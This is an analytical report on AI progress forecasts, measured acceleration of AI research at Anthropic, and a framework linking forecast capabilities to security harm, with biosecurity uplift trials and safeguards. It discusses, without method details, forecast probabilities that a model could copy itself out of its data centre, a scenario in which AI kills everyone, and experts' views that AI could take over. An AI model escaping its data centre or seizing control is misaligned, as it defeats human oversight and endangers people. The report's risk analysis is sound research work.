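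Here d is how many times as much research effort the next doubling needs as the last one. The exponent a, between 0 and 1, measures how much extra labour helps when computing power for experiments stays the same. Doubling the labour doubles the research done if a is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.41 if a is 0.5, because the additional researchers have to share the same chips. Progress accelerates when the ratio is below 1. The table uses invented values and assumes the first doubling takes 12 months.

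| Case | d | a | Ratio | First four doublings, in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is enough, ideas get harder slowly | 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 |
| Labour is enough, ideas get harder quickly | 2.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 12, 15, 18.8, 23.4 |
| Ideas get harder slowly, computing power is scarce | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.06 | 12, 12.7, 13.5, 14.3 |

In the first case, even an unlimited number of future doublings would take no more than 48 months in total. Software cannot improve without limit, so the formula must eventually fail, but possibly long after AI has overtaken people. The third case differs from the first only in its shortage of computing power, which is enough to cancel the acceleration. Real companies also buy more chips, which speeds up progress in all three cases.

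### Cotra's and Davidson's models

The best-known early model did not include AI speeding up AI research. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated when developers could afford to train transformative AI. She assumed the human brain performs very roughly 10^15 operations a second. Over the billion or so seconds it takes a person to grow up, that comes to 10^24 operations, her lowest estimate of what training would need. Her highest estimate, about 10^41, was based on the computation in animals' nervous systems over all of evolution. She gave most of the weight to estimates in between, which were based on how much training a neural network of roughly brain-like size would need.

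Cotra then projected chip prices, algorithms and budgets to find the year when the required amount of computing would become affordable. Her median was about 2050, and in 2022 she revised it to about 2040. The result depends mostly on the weights given to the different estimates of required computing, since the lowest and highest differ by a factor of 10^17. In the model, algorithms improve at a set rate regardless of how capable AI has become.

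Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, added the feedback loop in 2023. His model's inputs are the computing power needed to train AI that can do every cognitive task, the smaller amount needed for AI that can do 20% of them, the growth of investment, and the returns to research on chips and software. As AI takes over more tasks, research speeds up, so AI can do the remaining tasks sooner. The main output is the time between 20% and 100% automation. Davidson gave about even odds that it would be less than three years, and about a one-in-four chance that it would be less than one. The result depends heavily on the ratio between the two computing requirements, which he had no way of measuring. He guessed that it was about 10,000, with a very wide range.

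Sarma and colleagues report that, as of early 2026, models based on computing power had central estimates for AGI in the 2030s. They recommend that independent institutions test these models as adversarially as climate models are tested, because the results already influence expectations and investment.

### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Its model gives dates for several milestones, including:

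- **Automated Coder:** the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR):** a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the best human researchers in the world without AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI):** AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The first version used METR's time horizons to estimate how much computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, an Automated Coder would need. The forecast date depends mostly on that estimate. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree about how sharply the horizon trend should bend upwards, and different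 answers give vastly different dates.

In August 2026 the group therefore added two other ways to set the requirement, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up their software engineers. The group prefers the second, which extrapolates the gain, defined as the speed-up minus one. Engineers who work 1.5 times as fast with AI have a gain of 0.5, so one doubling makes them twice as fast and another makes them three times as fast. The method needs a good measurement of the current speed-up, which is hard to get.

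### The AI 2027 scenario

The group is best known for Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, a detailed story that follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese rival, DeepCent. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and compared the project to the American military's practice of gaming out a war over Taiwan. Much of the plot concerns espionage, sabotage and government control of AI companies. In one ending the race continues and the AI kills everyone. In the other, the American government slows down and people survive, but power becomes highly concentrated. The main technical milestones, as Inference Magazine's *AI 2027*, a review of the scenario, gives them, are:

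| Milestone | Date | Speed of AI research, compared with no AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 times |
| Artificial superintelligence | April 2028 | 2,000 times |

The scenario's dates were earlier than its authors' median forecasts. In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and his co-authors explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI when they published, but that their medians were somewhat later. The two can differ because a forecaster may consider 2027 more likely than any other single year and still think AGI will probably arrive after it. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that the dates had been close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By publication that median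 was 2028. Lifland also acknowledged that adding detail makes a story less likely to come true as a whole.

### Model theft and hacking in the scenario

The part most directly useful to a security agency is a supplement, *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which uses a five-level security scale from RAND. A company at level 3 can withstand criminal syndicates with budgets of up to $1 million. Level 4 covers ordinary operations by state-backed groups with budgets of up to $10 million, and level 5 covers the top-priority operations of the most capable states, with budgets of up to $1 billion. To qualify for a level, a company must have a 95% chance of preventing such attackers from stealing its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, in under two months.

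Dean forecast that the leading American company would be at level 3 in December 2026 and reach level 5 only at the end of 2027. In the scenario, China steals the most advanced American model in early 2027, before the defences are ready. The supporting evidence is modest. At a workshop on AI security, 21 of 27 participants agreed that a state would most likely steal a frontier model from an American company before 2030, and 17 thought that no company would reach level 5 without government help and either legal compulsion or strong incentives. These answers support the general worry about theft much better than they support a date in early 2027.

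Research secrets are harder to protect than weights. Dean compared a kilobyte of key insights with about two terabytes of weights and said stealing the insights would take a million times less bandwidth, though his figures give a factor of two billion. An employee could memorise the insights, and Dean thought a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to get some of them. He assumed that 2,000 staff would have access in December 2026 and that 20 of them would be leaking to China, a rate he based loosely on the number of spies in the Manhattan Project. If he is even roughly right, a rival could copy an American company's methods without stealing a model.

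Dean also forecast AI's hacking ability. His "hacking horizon" is how long a top five-person team would take on tasks that AI completes in half of its attempts, at no greater cost than the team's.

| OpenBrain's best internal model | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench score | 40% | 80% | 100% | – | – | – |
| Hacking horizon | 10 minutes | 50 minutes | 5 hours | 24 hours | 400 hours | 200,000 hours |
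| AI research speed multiplier | 1.05 | 1.3 | 2 | 5 | 25 | 1,000 |
| Chance it could copy itself out of its data centre | <1% | <1% | <1% | 1% | 4% | 30% |

The early figures come from the trend on the Cybench hacking benchmark. For the later ones, Dean assumed that hacking ability would rise with the speed of AI research. The 500-fold jump in the last four months of 2027, measured in hours of hacking, therefore comes from the feedback loop in AI research, with no separate evidence from cyber security. The escape probabilities start from a poll of about ten people.

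Dean's Cybench forecast, the only one that can be checked, was a score of 80% for the end of 2025. That was within two percentage points of the best result and much closer than the median survey forecast. The comparison is inexact, because Dean was forecasting the score of an unreleased model with ten attempts at each problem.

### Criticism of the scenario

Inference Magazine agreed that very good coding agents were coming soon, but thought a superhuman coder could arrive at any time from 2027 to 2035. Its reviewer objected first to the scenario's assumption that each doubling of the time horizon would come faster than the last, which took AI from four-hour tasks to tasks of two years and seven months during 2026. Small changes to such an assumption have very large effects. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the time horizon becomes infinite within ten times the length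 of the first doubling. The reviewer also saw little reason to think that AI trained on hour-long tasks would learn much longer ones with almost no extra training. The best public models had reached only 27 hours by November 2026, which supports the objection. Unreleased models are probably ahead, but hardly by enough to close that gap.

The reviewer's second objection was to the fivefold speed-up in research from superhuman coders. In the scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 of these coders in March 2027, which leaves about 25 chips each for experiments. Ideas that work in small models often fail in large ones. One of the reviewer's sources said a company may therefore have to test a change at ten or twelve sizes, with each test taking days or weeks. Faster coding does not shorten these tests. The reviewer expected research to go 1.2 to 3 times as fast.

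A third objection has weakened. The reviewer thought it unrealistic for the leading company to have revenue of $120 billion a year by the second quarter of 2027, and noted that OpenAI did not expect to reach $125 billion until 2029. But OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion by July 2026, although the scenario's figure is for one company alone.

### The authors' changing dates

In 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts to later dates, and in 2026 they moved them to earlier ones. The table covers different milestones, so only rows about the same milestone are directly comparable.

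| Forecast made | By | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI 2027 team | AGI | Most likely year 2027, medians somewhat later |
| Late 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI | About 2030 |
| Start of 2026 | Kokotajlo / Lifland | Automated Coder | Late 2029 / early 2032 |
| Three months later | Kokotajlo / Lifland | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 / mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | SAR | Even chance before 2029 |
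| November 2026 | All the update's authors | SAR | Likely during 2027 |

The spring revisions appear in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and, for Lifland, in AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). The November forecast, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much. They also give TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

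The scenario was broadly right in describing the AI agents of 2025 as impressive but unreliable, with coding agents ahead of general assistants. Its accuracy since then depends on the measure. In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo still judged that progress was running behind the scenario, but by November they and their colleagues thought AI was speeding up AI progress 1.7 times, a speed-up the scenario had not expected for another five months. This figure is not directly comparable with the multiplier of 2 in Dean's table, because the scenario's multiplier covers only research on algorithms, while the 1.7 also counts progress from larger training runs.

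Less than three months before this estimate, even the most aggressive version of the group's own model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. After making the estimate, the group kept only the simulated futures that matched it, and their median date for SAR was February 2027. That date deserves less weight than its precision suggests, because it comes from the extreme runs of a model that had just made a large error. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Several use the same data from Anthropic, so their rough agreement is weaker support than it appears.

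### Measured acceleration at Anthropic

The figure of 1.7 comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks there from August to October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times as fast.

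The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computing did not explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

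The evidence that Anthropic sped up is fairly good. METR judged that AI caused most of the speedup, but the evidence for this is largely hidden. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the full version.

The figure also matters under Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a capability threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if automation plausibly explains the gain. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed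 an early-warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic said it was plausible that the overall factor was above 2. Its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. An analyst with only the public report would have thought the threshold was further away than Anthropic did.

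### How much faster the researchers work

If AI doubles the pace of overall progress, it must speed up researchers by much more. Cotra sets out the arithmetic:

1. Progress comes from larger training runs and better algorithms. If each contributes one unit a year, doubling the total from two units to four with no change in computing requires three units from algorithms. Cotra's estimate is that algorithms must improve 2.5 to three times as fast, which she widens to two to three times because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain.
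2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two are equally important (a = 0.5 in the equation above), labour must rise by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining the pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough estimate for today is ten times.

In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported that AI made them about 12 times as fast. These polls are poor evidence. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that staff answered with emoji reactions on Slack. METR (2026) had found in May that an earlier Anthropic survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

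OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep using frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. Tadepalli calculates that this implies researchers work about 1.3 times as fast. By the same reasoning, a sevenfold speed-up would mean that Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than lose frontier models, which he finds implausible. The OpenAI answers probably understate AI's total benefit, because they compare frontier models with GPT-5.2, which was already capable, rather than with no AI. Still, 1.3 and 12 are too far apart for either to be a safe basis for a forecast.

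### Forecasters who moved their dates in autumn 2026

METR's assessment changed many forecasts within two weeks. Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. The discussion soon reached defence readers through *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), an article in the trade publication Defense One, which reported that experts thought superintelligence could arrive as soon as the following year.

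These revisions should not count as separate evidence, since the forecasters were largely reacting to one assessment of one company. They do show that well-informed people had expected a smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz was not surprised, because employees of the leading companies had been saying for some time that progress was very fast.

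### The case for bottlenecks

People who expect slower progress mostly accept that Anthropic has sped up, but question the cause or how far the speed-up will go. Tadepalli, who at first largely endorsed METR's findings, argues that computing power for experiments may explain much of the gain. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but not for experiments, and a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling the usual growth rate of computing power for experiments makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast. The researcher speed-up implied by OpenAI's survey adds a factor of about 1.1. Multiplying the two gives roughly 1.4, which matches METR's estimate for all developers but is well below its estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic. Tadepalli accepts that AI's real contribution is probably larger than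 the survey implies.

Coding is also only part of research. Thomas Kwa of METR explains that if other work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only so far. A researcher who spends half the day on such work could at most double their output, even if coding took no time.

Google DeepMind's recent progress is some evidence against the view that having better internal models determines which company leads. Tadepalli observes that its newest models have caught up on public benchmarks, although most people assumed its internal models were weaker than OpenAI's and Anthropic's. He concedes that a gap between internal models may remain.

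Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects full automation of AI research sooner than he did before, but has moved only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating after automation until it produces superintelligence. He divides the feedback loop into three steps: better models supply more research labour, that labour increases total research effort, and that effort improves models. The first effect has been much stronger than he expected, and the third also seems somewhat stronger. The second step is the weakest, because extra labour may not add much to total research effort without more chips. Anthropic's progress is evidence against the possibility that extra labour barely helps, but not against the possibility that scarce computing power will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. Davidson thinks the outcome "could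 still go either way", and that automated research would make progress much faster even without an explosion.

An AI that surpasses every human at designing AI may still need data from laboratories, battlefields or hospitals to become expert in those fields. The AI Futures Project treats the step from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to a top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) as mostly more AI research, and Tadepalli points out that METR's findings don't show whether that is true. Biological weapons depend on slow laboratory work, so the need for real-world data could add years to a threat forecast. Much of the practice needed for hacking can be done on computers, so the delay there would probably be much shorter.

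Better records from the companies could settle part of the dispute. Sarma and colleagues call AI's contribution to AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains, and recommend that laboratories measure it in a standard form they could share if necessary. They suggest that planners revise any assumption of slow progress once AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. The records would also have to show how much computing power for experiments had grown, to separate the effect of AI labour from that of extra chips.

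## From a forecast capability to an estimate of harm

A security agency cannot estimate harm from a forecast of when a superhuman AI researcher will exist alone, because the forecast covers only the first step towards harm. Someone must then get hold of a dangerous system, want to misuse it and achieve more with it than they could have without it, and the defences against them must fail.

### The chain as a product

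For one kind of actor and one kind of attack over a stated period, the risk that AI adds is roughly:

added risk = C × A × T × U × D

C is the probability that the capability exists, A is the probability that the actor has access to it if it exists, and T is the probability that an actor with access tries to use it in an attack. U is the uplift, which is the probability that the attempt would succeed with AI if nobody stopped it, minus the same probability without AI. D is the probability that the defences fail.

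Suppose, with invented figures, that C is 80%, A is 50%, T is 5%, AI raises the chance of success from 2% to 12% (so U is 10 percentage points) and D is 30%. The product is 0.06%, or about one in 1,700. If new evidence made the capability certain, the result would rise only to 0.075%. If C stayed at 80% but a trial found an uplift of one point instead of ten, the result would fall to 0.006%. Once forecasters consider a capability likely, better evidence about the other factors can change the estimate much more than further work on when the capability will arrive.

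Those factors are also the least certain. If T, U and D could each be three times too high or too low, the product could be wrong by a factor of 27 in the worst case, and by nearly seven if the errors are independent.

| Factor | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| The capability exists | Benchmarks, time horizons, solved problems, forecasts |
| An actor has access | Release terms, tests of rival and open-weight models, known thefts |
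| The actor tries | Intelligence, past attacks, misuse that AI companies detect |
| AI improves the chance of success | Trials that compare people with and without AI |
| Defences fail | Tests of safeguards, records of past lapses |

The formula covers only people who would have attempted the attack anyway. If AI persuades someone else to try, that person's whole chance of success counts, not just the uplift. The factors also affect one another. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download both increases access and weakens its own safeguards, so an analyst has to estimate each factor assuming the earlier steps have happened.

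There is no standard method for filling in the steps between a forecast capability and an estimate of harm. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research, and its priorities include frameworks that connect AI capabilities to their effects on security and society. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argues that answering confidently whether AI could increase biological risk requires both a sound account of how it could do so and a robust way to test that account, but many arguments about AI and weapons offer only the account.

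### Access and the gap between the United States and China

An actor can buy access to a frontier model, download an open-weight model, steal a model or build one. Each route has its own access lag, the delay before a leading laboratory's capability reaches that actor. A paying customer waits until the company releases the model, and the company can then watch for misuse. Users of an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, can run it on their own machines and remove its safeguards. An actor that steals a model hardly has to wait. This may be why the participants in Gekker and colleagues' study ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems as their top priority.

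The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), measures how far Chinese AI models lag behind American ones. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published by NIST in May 2026, puts that open-weight model about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI used 16 benchmarks and 35 models. Its statistical method resembles that of the Epoch Capabilities Index, but it rates the difficulty of individual questions and uses the same slope for all of them. CAISI drew one trend line through the best American models and another through the best Chinese models. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines, in months.

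DeepSeek's own results put the model level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which suggested a lag of only about two months. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. CAISI's figure is probably better, because it committed to its tests in advance and included some that are not public, whereas DeepSeek chose which results to report. However, CAISI is part of a government that wants American companies to lead. When it published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates", according to NIST. But CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on one science benchmark, which suggests that it ran the newer model properly.

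The average lag hides large differences between subjects:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from a sample) |
| Software engineering (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Scientific reasoning (FrontierScience) | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |

DeepSeek's model was far behind in hacking, but in science it was about level with Opus 4.6, which was only about two months old. An analyst of biological risk who assumes an eight-month lag would therefore expect open-weight models to gain scientific knowledge later than they do. The tests may explain some of the closeness in science, since scores above 90% leave little room for a leading model to show a larger lead.

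Tests of a later Chinese model show a similar weakness in hacking. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Shen (2026) reported in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that analysts thought it could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks". Three days later CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). It includes results from ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The lag may be shorter on broader measures. A Mozilla report put China's open-weight models four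 months behind the American frontier, although still weaker on some benchmarks (Tom's Hardware, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*).

A lag in months can also stay the same while the gap in ability grows. When time horizons doubled every seven months, a model eight months behind had a little under half the leader's horizon. At 3.6 months per doubling, it has about a fifth. The larger gap matters to an analyst comparing American and Chinese power. But the absolute level matters more to an analyst worried about terrorists, because a follower eight months behind still reaches any dangerous level eight months after the leader.

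An actor that has a model may also lack the computing power to run many copies of it. Kimi K3's weights alone would fill about 1.4 terabytes at four bits per parameter, far more than one AI chip can hold, so a small group would have to rent or buy a powerful server. States face the same limit on a larger scale. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that the Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient. If the danger comes from millions of fast copies, as in Amodei's country of geniuses, a rival that stole the weights would still lack most of that capability. A single hacking operation needs much less computing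 power, so the shortage gives little protection against one.

### Who would try

A benchmark does not measure intent. This hardly matters for state hackers, because official cyber assessments already treat them as constantly active, so T, the probability of an attempted attack, is close to one. Other state uses of AI may take longer to appear, because armed forces can be slow to adopt new technology.

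Terrorists are harder to judge. They have usually preferred cheap, reliable and adaptable weapons to sophisticated ones, and many past warnings about their use of new technology have not come true. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that extremists will use AI opportunistically as it becomes part of everyday software, with effects that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Propaganda and recruitment are likely to be among the main uses. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should treat conventional attacks as about as important as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and hire terrorism experts to do so.

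The case for keeping the focus on biology is that a biological attack could kill so many people. An attack that kills 50 people would have to be 2,000 times as likely as one that kills 100,000 to contribute as much to expected deaths. But many more people are able and willing to attempt the smaller attack, and AI may help them sooner, so an agency that studied only the worst cases could miss the most likely use of AI.

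Past restraint is also an imperfect guide, because some groups may have held back from difficult attacks only because they lacked the means. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces in full an October 2026 reply in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had seen and blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons. The word "potential" leaves open how serious the attempts were. Anthropic can see only what people do on its own service, and no company is likely to notice if someone runs an open-weight model on a private server. Reports of blocked misuse therefore probably undercount attempts by the people who take the most care to hide.

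### What the uplift trials found

The best evidence on uplift comes from randomised trials, in which researchers assign people by chance to work with or without AI. In 2025 Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran one with 153 novices over eight weeks. Everyone had internet access and the laboratory materials they needed, but few instructions. One group could also use several leading AI models, some with biological safeguards removed so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. The main measure was the share of people who completed three core laboratory tasks.

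Before the results were in, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, give these medians:

| | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' forecast | 8% | 16% |
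| Forecast of the whole sample | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The group with AI did slightly worse, but the difference was not statistically significant. The percentages correspond to about four successes among 77 people with AI and five among 76 without. With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it is wide, roughly 0.2 to 2.8. The results therefore do not rule out that AI doubled the success rate, but a fivefold improvement is very unlikely.

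The virologists knew the work best but made the largest errors. Parry and colleagues warn that one noisy result is not enough to show that forecasting skill helps more than subject knowledge. Still, the errors were overestimates, whereas forecasters have mostly underestimated AI performance on benchmarks.

The trial gives little evidence about trained scientists, who can recognise a good suggestion and carry it out. It also lasted only eight weeks, and a determined group might work for much longer. The models date from mid-2025, well over a year ago. Forecasters who had seen the results predicted a median success rate with AI of 7% if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. In his October reply, Amodei mentioned "concerning results in bio uplift trials" as a reason for Anthropic's strong safeguards, but gave no figures. Newer models may well provide more uplift, but an outsider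 would need the group sizes and success rates to estimate how much.

### A worked example: AI and epidemics

Another Forecasting Research Institute study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, went from a capability to an estimate of harm in one step. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again on the assumption that AI had reached various levels of ability by early 2026.

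The median expert estimate of the risk was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a written test of solving problems with laboratory experiments. Superforecasters gave similar answers. Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. FRI and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had reached it in April 2025, within months of the survey.

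An analyst who accepted the experts' date would have put the yearly risk at 0.3% for 2028 and expected it to rise to 1.5% in the 2030s. One who knew about o3 but accepted the experts' other judgments would have used 1.5% for 2028. The table compares these estimates and shows the effect of safeguards, which the experts judged in a separate scenario. The second column assumes that the risk is the same every year. The third multiplies the yearly risk by 100,000 deaths, so it is a minimum.

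| Assumption | Risk in one year | Risk over five years | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assumption about AI | 0.3% | 1.5% | 300 |
| AI matches top virologists on the test | 1.5% | 7.3% | 1,500 |
| AI lets half of non-experts make influenza virus | 1.25% | 6.1% | 1,250 |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | 2.0% | 400 |

So an error of at least five years in the date of one test result made the assessment five times too low, by the experts' own reasoning. They had not made a mistake about biology. The two figures are consistent only if they had given the early result less than a one-in-five chance, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%, which would leave no risk at all in the other cases. (Medians do not have to obey this rule exactly.)

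There is good reason to doubt, however, that the true risk rose fivefold in April 2025. When people imagine that AI has passed a hard test, they probably also imagine that it has improved in other ways, including at helping in a laboratory. The 1.5% would then be an estimate of the risk after all those improvements, and not all of them had happened when AI passed the test. FRI's later survey supports this explanation. Its 77 forecasters answered after o3 had passed the virology test, and their median estimate of the 2028 risk was still 0.3%, for an outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The panel was different, the question differed slightly, and some forecasters may not have known about o3. But if they had known the result and agreed with the first panel's reasoning, their median estimate should have been close to 1.5%.

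The laboratory trial changed their estimates only a little. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also forecast the risk if a future trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without, and the median was 0.7%. That is only a little over twice the original 0.3%, even though AI would have made success five times as likely, presumably because access to materials, intent and defences would not have changed. Their "human-caused" outbreaks also included laboratory accidents, which would not become more likely if chatbots gave terrorists more help.

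An agency quoting any of these medians should also quote the spread. In the first round of the later survey, a quarter of forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or below, and another quarter put it at 1% or above, at least 200 times as high. The middle half of the answers drew much closer together after the forecasters saw the trial results and each other's forecasts.

### What safeguards did to the estimate

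In the scenario where AI let half of non-experts make influenza virus, the experts considered two kinds of protection. Companies would keep their frontier models' weights private and make the models resistant to jailbreaks, which are tricks that get around a model's safety rules. Governments would require firms that sell synthetic genetic material to check both customers and orders. The experts estimated that together these measures would cut the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%. That would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added to the baseline, or almost nine-tenths.

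That result depends on both protections working. Private weights help only until an open-weight model reaches the same ability, and in science the access lag may be just a few months. Checks on orders would still help then, because they work regardless of which model a customer has used. But the checks also depend on other countries, because a buyer refused in one place could order from another.

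Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's document, reports that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen conversations for dangerous content. After finding the gap, the company raised its past estimate of risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low". An analyst who had assumed during those months that the filters worked as described would have used too low a value for D, and no outside test of the model's abilities would have corrected it.

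### Capability thresholds and dangers that tests cannot rule out

AI companies use a simpler method than multiplying five uncertain factors. They test each new model against their capability thresholds and promise precautions for any that it reaches. For example, a company might promise to add filters and guard the weights more closely before it sells a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such safety frameworks in 2025. Most of these measures are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to require some by law.

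The rule for doubtful cases matters most. A company can wait to act until tests show a model is dangerous, or it can act unless tests show it is not. Several companies followed the second rule when they added safeguards against biological misuse in 2025.

The epidemic study helps explain why that can be sensible. If the danger in its scenario were real, the safeguards would prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year (0.85% of 100,000). If there were only a 10% chance that it was real, they would still prevent 85. Filters have drawbacks, including blocking some biologists' legitimate questions, but a company that waited for proof would risk a large loss to avoid a fairly small but certain one.

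The same rule makes a company's announcement harder for a government to interpret. If a company applies the precautions for a threshold because it could not rule out the danger, an analyst learns that the tests were inconclusive, but much less about whether the model is dangerous. This will happen more often as models become too capable for the tests to measure. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on the model's mistakes, such as focusing on poorly chosen measures of success, and partly on information from Anthropic and the general trend.

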